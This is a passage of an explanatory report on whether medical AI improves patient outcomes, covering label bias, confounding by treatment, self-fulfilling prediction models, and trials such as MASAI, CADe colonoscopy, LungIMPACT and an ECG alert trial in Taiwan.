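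One remedy is to predict several outcomes together. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with equal scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with costs, which reduced that excess by 84%.

A count of illnesses has a similar weakness, because it includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. Black patients in the study had more illnesses than White patients but fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and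 examines the choice of risk factors as well as the label. Past spending, for instance, helps predict future costs partly because the same barriers to care persist from year to year.

### Illness that never reaches the records

A stroke appears in hospital records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor diagnoses it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer drew attention to this problem in 2017, when they predicted strokes among emergency patients. Some of the strongest predictors, such as an earlier stroke, made medical sense, but others, such as a sinus infection or screening for colon cancer, did not. This is probably because people who often see doctors are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

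In a hypothetical population, 10,000 people see doctors often and 10,000 rarely do, and each group has 100 strokes. If doctors diagnose 90 strokes in the first group and 60 in the second, an AI trained on the records will rate the first group as 50% riskier. It will also look accurate on new patients from the same hospitals. A health system that used it to decide who is offered preventive care would favor the people who already get the most care.

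Researchers can avoid much of this distortion by choosing outcomes that don't depend on a visit to the doctor. The knee study asked all its participants about their pain, and the Swedish study of sudden cardiac death used death certificates. But death certificates leave out non-fatal strokes, and questioning or examining everyone is expensive. When only some patients were tested, researchers can look at what later happened to the untested patients, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did in their study of heart attack testing. Even then, a patient who has a mild heart attack at home and never returns to hospital will look healthy in the records. Combining several hospital diagnoses won't solve the problem, because people who avoid doctors are likely to be missing all of them.

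### Treatment that hides the danger

In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those in danger and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program that learned simple rules from patients' records learned that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home.

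Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if treated in intensive care and 25% would die if sent home. An AI trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk, well below the 11% death rate among all patients in the project's data. If a hospital then sent 1,000 such patients home, 250 would die instead of 50.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight people can read and change.

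Caruana and colleagues later built a more flexible model that doctors can still inspect and edit. On data from 14,199 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk for people with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, and the researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.

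Correcting the asthma error would probably lower the model's AUROC on these records, even though it would make the model safer to use.

Editing the model only partly fixes the problem, and someone has to notice it first. Deleting the asthma factor makes the model score these patients as if asthma made no difference, when their risk without hospital care is much higher than average. The model may also recover some of the deleted information from related factors, such as wheezing. An expert can instead raise the predicted risk by hand, but has to guess by how much.

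The explanation for the asthma pattern is partly a guess. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, reports that doctors thought people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. That advantage would continue if hospitals changed whom they admitted, but the benefit of intensive care would not. The right correction therefore depends on how much each contributed to the pattern.

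To estimate each patient's risk with and without intensive care, a causal model needs records of similar patients who received different care. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records can't show what would have happened to them at home. If doctors sent only the mildest cases home, home care will look safer than it is, unless the records show how ill each patient was.

Randomizing patients' care would avoid these problems, but Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to do this just to get better data. They are clearly right about pneumonia patients with asthma, since doctors have good reason to think sending them home is dangerous. A randomized trial is easier to justify when doctors are unsure which treatment is better.

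### High risk but little benefit

Suppose a hospital can treat only 1,000 of its 3,000 patients. An AI that correctly predicts who would die without treatment can still direct treatment to the wrong people, because the benefit to a patient is the risk of death without treatment minus the risk with it. The patients at highest risk without treatment may not be the ones it helps most.

| Risk without treatment | Patients | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated | Lives saved by treatment |
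|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 600 | 580 | 20 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Low | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Treating the high-risk group saves 20 lives, while treating the medium-risk group saves 100. The patients at highest risk may be too ill for the treatment to work. An AI trained to predict deaths among untreated patients could estimate the third column perfectly without providing any information about the fourth.

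Choosing patients by risk is sensible if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it prevented a third of the deaths in each group, it would save 200 lives in the high-risk group, 100 in the medium and about 17 in the low. Hospitals that used the cost algorithm made a similar assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help, and assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most.

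The patients most likely to have a bad outcome may not be the ones an intervention helps most. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) examined a programme to reduce hospital readmissions. The programme seemed less effective for patients with a higher predicted risk, and the researchers concluded that choosing patients by estimated benefit instead of predicted risk might do far more good.

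*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found the same problem outside medicine, in an experiment that reminded students to renew their financial aid. Reminding the students least likely to apply on time, an obvious plan, did significantly worse than choosing students by how much a reminder was likely to change their behaviour. The researchers concluded that the plan had the opposite of its intended effect.

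The remedy is to predict benefit, preferably with data from randomized trials, but this is much harder than predicting risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by treatment effect did substantially better than choosing them by risk when the effects could be estimated reliably. To simulate reliable estimates, the researchers gave the model some of the outcomes in advance. The advantage may shrink with limited data and without those outcomes.

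By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial at the invented hospital would need about 290 patients per arm to detect the benefit in the medium-risk group, but about 9,500 per arm to detect it in the high-risk group. Predictions for individuals are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can also be moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk, even if others would gain more. This argument is more convincing for cash or nursing support than for a drug that barely works in the sickest patients. In the invented hospital, giving the highest-risk patients priority would lead to 80 more deaths.

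### Harmful predictions that come true

An AI can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, and illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those most likely to survive six months, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

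Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so a cancer centre keeps giving them radiotherapy and stops giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who were benefiting.

Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

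| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 350 survive, 150 die | 350 survive, 150 die |
| Fast-growing tumours | 250 survive, 250 die | 150 survive, 350 die |
| Total deaths | 400 | 500 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a model that makes only two different predictions, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the proportion of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the proportion of those who died who had fast-growing ones. Before the change these were 350 out of 600 and 250 out of 400, and afterwards both were 350 out of 500. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because 100 of the patients it predicted would do badly have died for lack of treatment.

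The proof assumes a simple situation:

- Patients fall into two groups, such as those with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, and some patients in each group survive while others die.
- Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

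If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and treatment doesn't make it less likely in either group, the model's AUROC will stay the same or rise. The model is also harmful if doctors used to treat everyone and the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it. Both results hold however accurate the model was beforehand, so a high score on past records doesn't rule out harm.

Conversely, a model can score worse because it helps patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 500 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and doctors give them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that monitored only AUROC might abandon the model even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

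Under the proof's assumptions, a change in AUROC can still show whether the model caused harm, but only if the hospital knows which patients doctors treated before they began using the model.

| Patients treated after adoption | Patients treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
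| Those likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

Few real hospitals fit this table because doctors usually treat some patients and not others. The researchers left that case, and models with more than two groups, to future work.

They also examined calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. They proved that, in this simple situation, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after adoption has not changed anyone's chances. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or treatment made no difference to those whose care changed. Good calibration after adoption can therefore be a sign that a model is useless for choosing treatment.

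Poor calibration can be more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do. In the heart attack example, it predicts a 40% risk for a group whose actual rate is 20%. The direction of the error correctly suggests harm in the first example and benefit in the second. But a new drug or a change in the kinds of patients could produce the same errors.

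People often retrain a poorly calibrated model on recent data. At the cancer centre, this would make matters worse, because the new model would predict that only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, which would seem to justify withholding their radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no example of a real model doing harm in this way, but in their simulations, harmful models became more accurate even when the treatment's effect was not extreme and varied little between groups. Some doctors also use predictions as the imaginary centre did. For instance, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. Withholding treatment may be the right decision, but the score's accuracy can't show that it is.

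The researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, deaths rose from 40% to 50%. A trial that randomized individual patients could detect that increase with about 390 patients in each arm, but randomizing clinicians would require more patients. If such a trial isn't feasible, the researchers suggest smaller clinical studies. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption may also reveal harm, but it has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparison in the Scottish troponin trial.

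## Does AI that finds more cancers and polyps help patients?

AI helps doctors find more breast cancers and bowel polyps, but no trial has shown that it prevents deaths from breast or bowel cancer. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, in which AI cut radiologists' work by almost half without a large increase in cancers found later. In an English trial of chest X-rays, AI sped up radiologists' reports, but patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed or treated significantly sooner.

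### Computer-aided detection before modern AI

In 1998 US regulators approved the first program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to look at again. In studies of old films, such programs had marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. The public insurer Medicare soon paid extra for this computer-aided detection, and most US clinics adopted it.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US clinics, seven of which began using computer-aided detection software. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

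Newer software on digital mammograms did no better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Those who read mammograms both with and without the software caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

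Neither study was randomized, so differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a small benefit. But a plausible reason for the failure is that the programs marked so many harmless spots that radiologists learned to dismiss the marks, including some that were right. A reader study can show which cancers a program marks, but not how a busy radiologist will respond to the marks after seeing thousands of false ones.

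### How the Swedish trial worked

Modern AI had a much better test in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI sorted the scans.

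A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the researchers asked radiologists to read the image before turning the marks on.

Radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. The researchers told them to recall women the program ranked in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of this group. Overruling the program this often probably helped prevent the many false alarms that older software had caused.

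| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no extra false alarms. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. The counts in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

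The gain in detection grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these women from the full-trial totals gives rates of about 7.2 and 4.6 for the rest. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it. Chance probably contributed too, since the rate fell in the group without AI.

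### Which extra cancers the AI found

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they were still confined to where they began and might never become dangerous. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

Hernström and colleagues think most of these cancers were worth finding. The least aggressive grade of in situ cancer was no more common with AI, and radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group. But the figures also raise some concern about overdiagnosis. Radiologists using AI found 100 grade I invasive cancers, which look the least aggressive under the microscope, compared with 67 in the other group. That difference accounts for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers.

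### Testing the "12% reduction" in interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, which is the source of the widely reported 12% reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), for instance, attributes the reduction to the AI.

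The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

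But the researchers had designed MASAI to test whether screening would become appreciably worse if AI halved the number of readings for most women. Before a non-inferiority trial like this begins, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest deterioration they would accept in return for the new method's other advantages. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the deterioration is below that margin.

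MASAI's margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so AI passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. A 20% rise would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies risking such a rise is a matter of judgment, but the most likely result is no increase in interval cancers.

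The trial had only about 90 interval cancers in each group, so it could reliably detect only a fall of about 35% or more. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The result supports using AI to save work in a programme like Sweden's, where two radiologists already read each mammogram and most radiologists in the trial were experienced. In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI can't save work by replacing a second reading.

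Gommers and colleagues also report that the AI group had fewer of the most worrying interval cancers, such as those larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48). They present these comparisons as descriptive, and none of the differences they list is large enough to rule out chance.

### What interval cancers can and cannot show

The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a better surrogate than the number of cancers found at screening. A program can increase detections by finding harmless tumours, but doctors usually diagnose an interval cancer because it has caused symptoms. Interval cancers also tend to be aggressive. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of all cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis. If screening catches more of the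 dangerous cancers in time, fewer should appear between rounds.

In MASAI, AI led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, a difference of 65 that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without AI, those 65 cancers would have remained undiagnosed until at least the next screening round. If AI mostly found cancers earlier instead of adding to overdiagnosis, the AI group should have fewer cancers at that round.

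For the same reason, the trial's increase in sensitivity, which Gommers and colleagues report as 73.8% to 80.5%, is less reassuring than it looks. They count a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed as an interval cancer, so every harmless tumour found at screening counts as a success. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 out of 431).

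Even a real fall in interval cancers would not prove that fewer women die. In the ovarian screening trial described earlier, stage IV cancers fell but deaths did not clearly fall. If AI prevented 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and earlier treatment saved one in five of those patients, about four fewer women would die for every 100,000 screened, which is probably too small an effect for any single trial to detect.

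### Using AI to choose women for MRI

AI can also direct extra tests to the women most likely to need them. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, a program estimated the risk of breast cancer in women whose mammograms looked clear. Researchers then randomly assigned 1,315 women it rated as high-risk to an MRI scan or no further test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in *The Lancet* on November 30.

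The main outcome was "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months it occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women offered MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 women not offered it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women compared with 17. These numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

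This is stronger evidence about interval cancers than MASAI provides. It also avoids a problem described in the previous section, because the researchers randomized the extra test instead of assuming that high-risk women would benefit from it. But every woman in the comparison had a high AI score, so the trial shows the value of MRI for such women without showing the value of using AI to choose them.

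MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the trial that used AI to choose whom to scan, compared with 4.1 in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that chose women by breast density. That suggests AI picks better candidates. However, the trials took place in different countries and years, and a fair test would apply both selection methods to the same population.

### More polyps, but perhaps no fewer cancers

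During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps they find. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, although most small ones never do. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) summarizes 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. In six smaller trials, AI reduced the proportion of adenomas that doctors missed from 35% to 16%.

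Much of the increase came from small adenomas and from polyps that could not become cancer. With AI, doctors found polyps that could not become cancer in 34.0% of patients, up from 28.8% without it. The evidence is weaker for advanced lesions, which are more likely to become cancer. The proportion of patients with at least one advanced lesion rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, a small but statistically significant increase. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy rose from 0.12 to 0.13, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

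None of the 44 trials measured later cancers or deaths, so researchers used a computer model to simulate 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. The results per 10,000 people were as follows.

| Outcome over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
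| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

By these estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for every cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is close to certain because guidelines call for it when doctors find adenomas, but the reduction in cancer is much less certain.

The model relies on an observational study in which patients of doctors who found more adenomas were less likely to develop cancer later. Those doctors may also have been better at removing polyps completely or at spotting flat lesions that are easy to miss. AI that mostly helps doctors find more tiny polyps would not necessarily lower cancer risk by the same amount.

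A trial could test the model's prediction directly, but detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000 would require about 98,000 patients in each arm. The trial would also have to follow them for ten years, and by then hospitals would be using different software.

### Why guideline panels gave different advice

In 2025, three panels published advice based on essentially the same trials and the same model. In the *BMJ* guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advised against routine use of AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised in favour, by 13 votes to six. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. The two recommendations were weak, meaning that informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

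The panels disagreed more about values than about facts. Foroutan and colleagues gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while the European majority gave more weight to the chance of preventing a cancer. Each claimed that most well-informed patients would share its view, but Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found studies of what patients want from AI in colonoscopy. The American panel also considered the staff and money required. Larry Kim, a gastroenterologist who was not on that panel, told GI & Hepatology News (article also carried by The Hospitalist, 2025) that bodies with different priorities could reasonably decide for or against using AI.

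The panels' membership may have mattered. The *BMJ* panel had 11 health professionals, seven specialists in research methods and three patient partners. The European society recruited colonoscopy experts who were familiar with the AI, but excluded anyone with a financial interest from voting. The European recommendation also covered only screening and the follow-up of earlier polyps, whereas the *BMJ* one included patients with symptoms.

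The case against routine use seems slightly stronger, because the burden is well established and the benefit is not. But a patient who fears cancer more than another colonoscopy has a good reason to choose AI. The AGA planned to update its advice within one to two years, as more evidence emerged on whether AI improves outcomes.

### Do doctors lose skill?

If doctors come to rely on AI, they may get worse at finding polyps without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI for some colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The proportion of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6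 to 10.5).

A drop of that size would cancel most of the eight-point gain from AI in the randomized trials, and it would affect patients whenever the system was off or unavailable. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients, and the clinics were also doing many more colonoscopies in the second period. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer polyps even if their skills were unchanged. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A better test would randomize doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all work without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish result is a reason to keep checking how well doctors perform unaided.

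The randomized trials could not have revealed this problem clearly, because in many of them the same doctors performed colonoscopies both with and without AI. If using AI made those doctors less careful when it was off, their results in the comparison group would have been worse than usual, and AI would have looked more useful than it was.

### Faster reports on chest X-rays

The LungIMPACT study in England tested whether AI could speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. It analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital groups. An AI read the X-rays every day but moved abnormal ones to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

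| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Patients' cancers were also not at an earlier stage at diagnosis. Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that the delay came from everything after the report, such as telling the patient and arranging a CT scan. Saving 13 hours makes little difference because the next step takes weeks. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon.

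An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that faster access to staff and scanners would help. When staff read the X-ray immediately, without AI, and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

LungIMPACT could not show whether AI finds cancers that radiologists miss, because AI was available on all days. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal and the radiologist classified as normal. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both classified it as abnormal. Acting on the AI's result might have helped some of them. But experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI's and radiologist's classifications differed and found nothing that needed action in 81%, so following up every difference would create a lot of unnecessary work.

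The number of cancers AI detects is, by itself, weak evidence that it helps patients. For example, *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026), a study from Central and Eastern Europe, reports that 41 hospitals ran AI on 494,688 routine chest X-rays. Doctors followed up 4,288 of them and found 209 new cancers, or about one for every 20 followed up. Almost half of the patients whose ages could be assessed were outside the age range for lung screening in the Czech Republic.

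The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have found without AI. The presenter, chief technology officer of the AI company Carebot, said the study allowed doctors to find patients earlier. The supporting evidence is that 44% of the newly diagnosed patients had cancers at stages I to III, compared with 29% of patients with previously known or treated cancer. But the second group may well include people whose disease had returned or progressed, so comparing the groups doesn't show what stage the new cancers would have reached without AI. The Mayo Lung Project, described earlier, also found extra cancers with chest X-rays, but it did not reduce deaths.

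### The next large trial

England began a much larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. The trial is called Early Detection using Information Technology in Health, or EDITH (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), and has 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and assess whether AI improves early detection (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

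Recruitment on that schedule would end in late 2029. England invites women for screening every three years, so a full count of interval cancers would take until about 2032. If the researchers compare two equal groups and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, EDITH could reliably detect a fall of about 15%, slightly larger than MASAI's disputed 12%. The longer gap between English screening rounds should produce more interval cancers, which might make the trial sensitive enough to detect a 12% fall. A difference in deaths would take longer to appear and be much harder to detect.

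## Have AI warnings and decision aids improved patients' health?

A few AI warnings and decision aids have improved patients' health. In randomized trials, warnings that hospital patients were in danger reduced deaths in Taiwan and the United States, and a decision aid for stroke in China reduced later strokes, heart attacks and related deaths. Other tools changed care without a clear effect on health. An AI stethoscope in Britain made little difference, at least partly because doctors seldom used it. Most medical AI has never been tested in a trial of this kind.

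### How few tools have been tested on health

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a patient-important main outcome, such as death or serious illness. A co-author explains in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the usual route to clearance requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not require it to improve patients' health.

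Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance. They also left out trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. But even if the number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no such trial. The study did not look at other medical devices, so it is unclear whether AI is unusual in this respect.

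In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 trials published from 2018 to late 2023 and found a favourable main result in 70. In 46 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the number of polyps found. Another 18 measured the management of care, typically by how long a patient's blood sugar or blood pressure stayed within a target range, and 17 of those had favourable results. Eric Topol, a co-author, wrote in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the trials had aimed mainly to reduce deaths.

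A later review of heart and stroke care shows some progress. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Imperial College London, Oxford and elsewhere, covers the 31 trials found in a search up to April 2026. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of them. In all six trials that timed a procedure, AI made it faster, but only three of the 31 had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint.

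All three of those trials were positive. One used AI to guide catheter ablation, in which cardiologists destroy small areas of heart tissue to treat atrial fibrillation. It measured how often the irregular rhythm came back, which is arguably still a surrogate for strokes and symptoms. Of the other two, one measured deaths in Taiwan, and the other measured new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths in China.

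### Text messages about dangerous heart tracings

In the Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, doctors received an AI's report on the ECGs of about half of the 15,965 patients. If the predicted risk of death was high, they also received a text message within minutes. Chin Lin, who led the research, said the researchers asked doctors to take the alerts seriously and decide on the best care themselves (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

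Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The death rate was 17% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%), or about 55 fewer deaths. Nearly all the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the AI rated as high-risk. Their death rate was 31% lower with alerts, which Topol puts at about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients. The alerts also led doctors to give these patients more intensive care.

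Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the others, a reduction of more than 90%. But the confidence interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction. An interval that wide implies only about one cardiac death in the alert group and perhaps a dozen in the other, so a few deaths either way would change the percentage a great deal. Unlike counting deaths, deciding whether a death was cardiac also takes judgment.

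The drop in cardiac deaths also accounts for less than a third of the benefit. Cardiac deaths fell by 2.2 per 100 high-risk patients, while deaths from all causes fell by about seven. Most of the patients the alerts seem to have saved would therefore have died of something else, which is odd if the AI worked by revealing hidden heart disease. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, suggested to Merschel that the benefit may have come from doctors spending more time with these patients and doing more tests. That explanation fits the figures better. The benefit would still be real, but a simpler way of choosing patients for extra attention might achieve much of it.

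The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Reliably detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% takes about 12,000 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. This trial had about 8,000, so its significant result may exaggerate the benefit.

The same 39 doctors treated both groups, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. If doctors learned from the alerts, the benefit would have looked smaller, as explained earlier. But if patients with alerts received attention or intensive care beds that would otherwise have gone to the other group, some of the difference would have come from worse outcomes in that group. By late 2023, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan were using the system. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, another review, notes that several of the researchers declared a financial benefit from the system.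 An independent repeat of the trial would therefore be especially valuable.

### An alert that found disease but saved no lives

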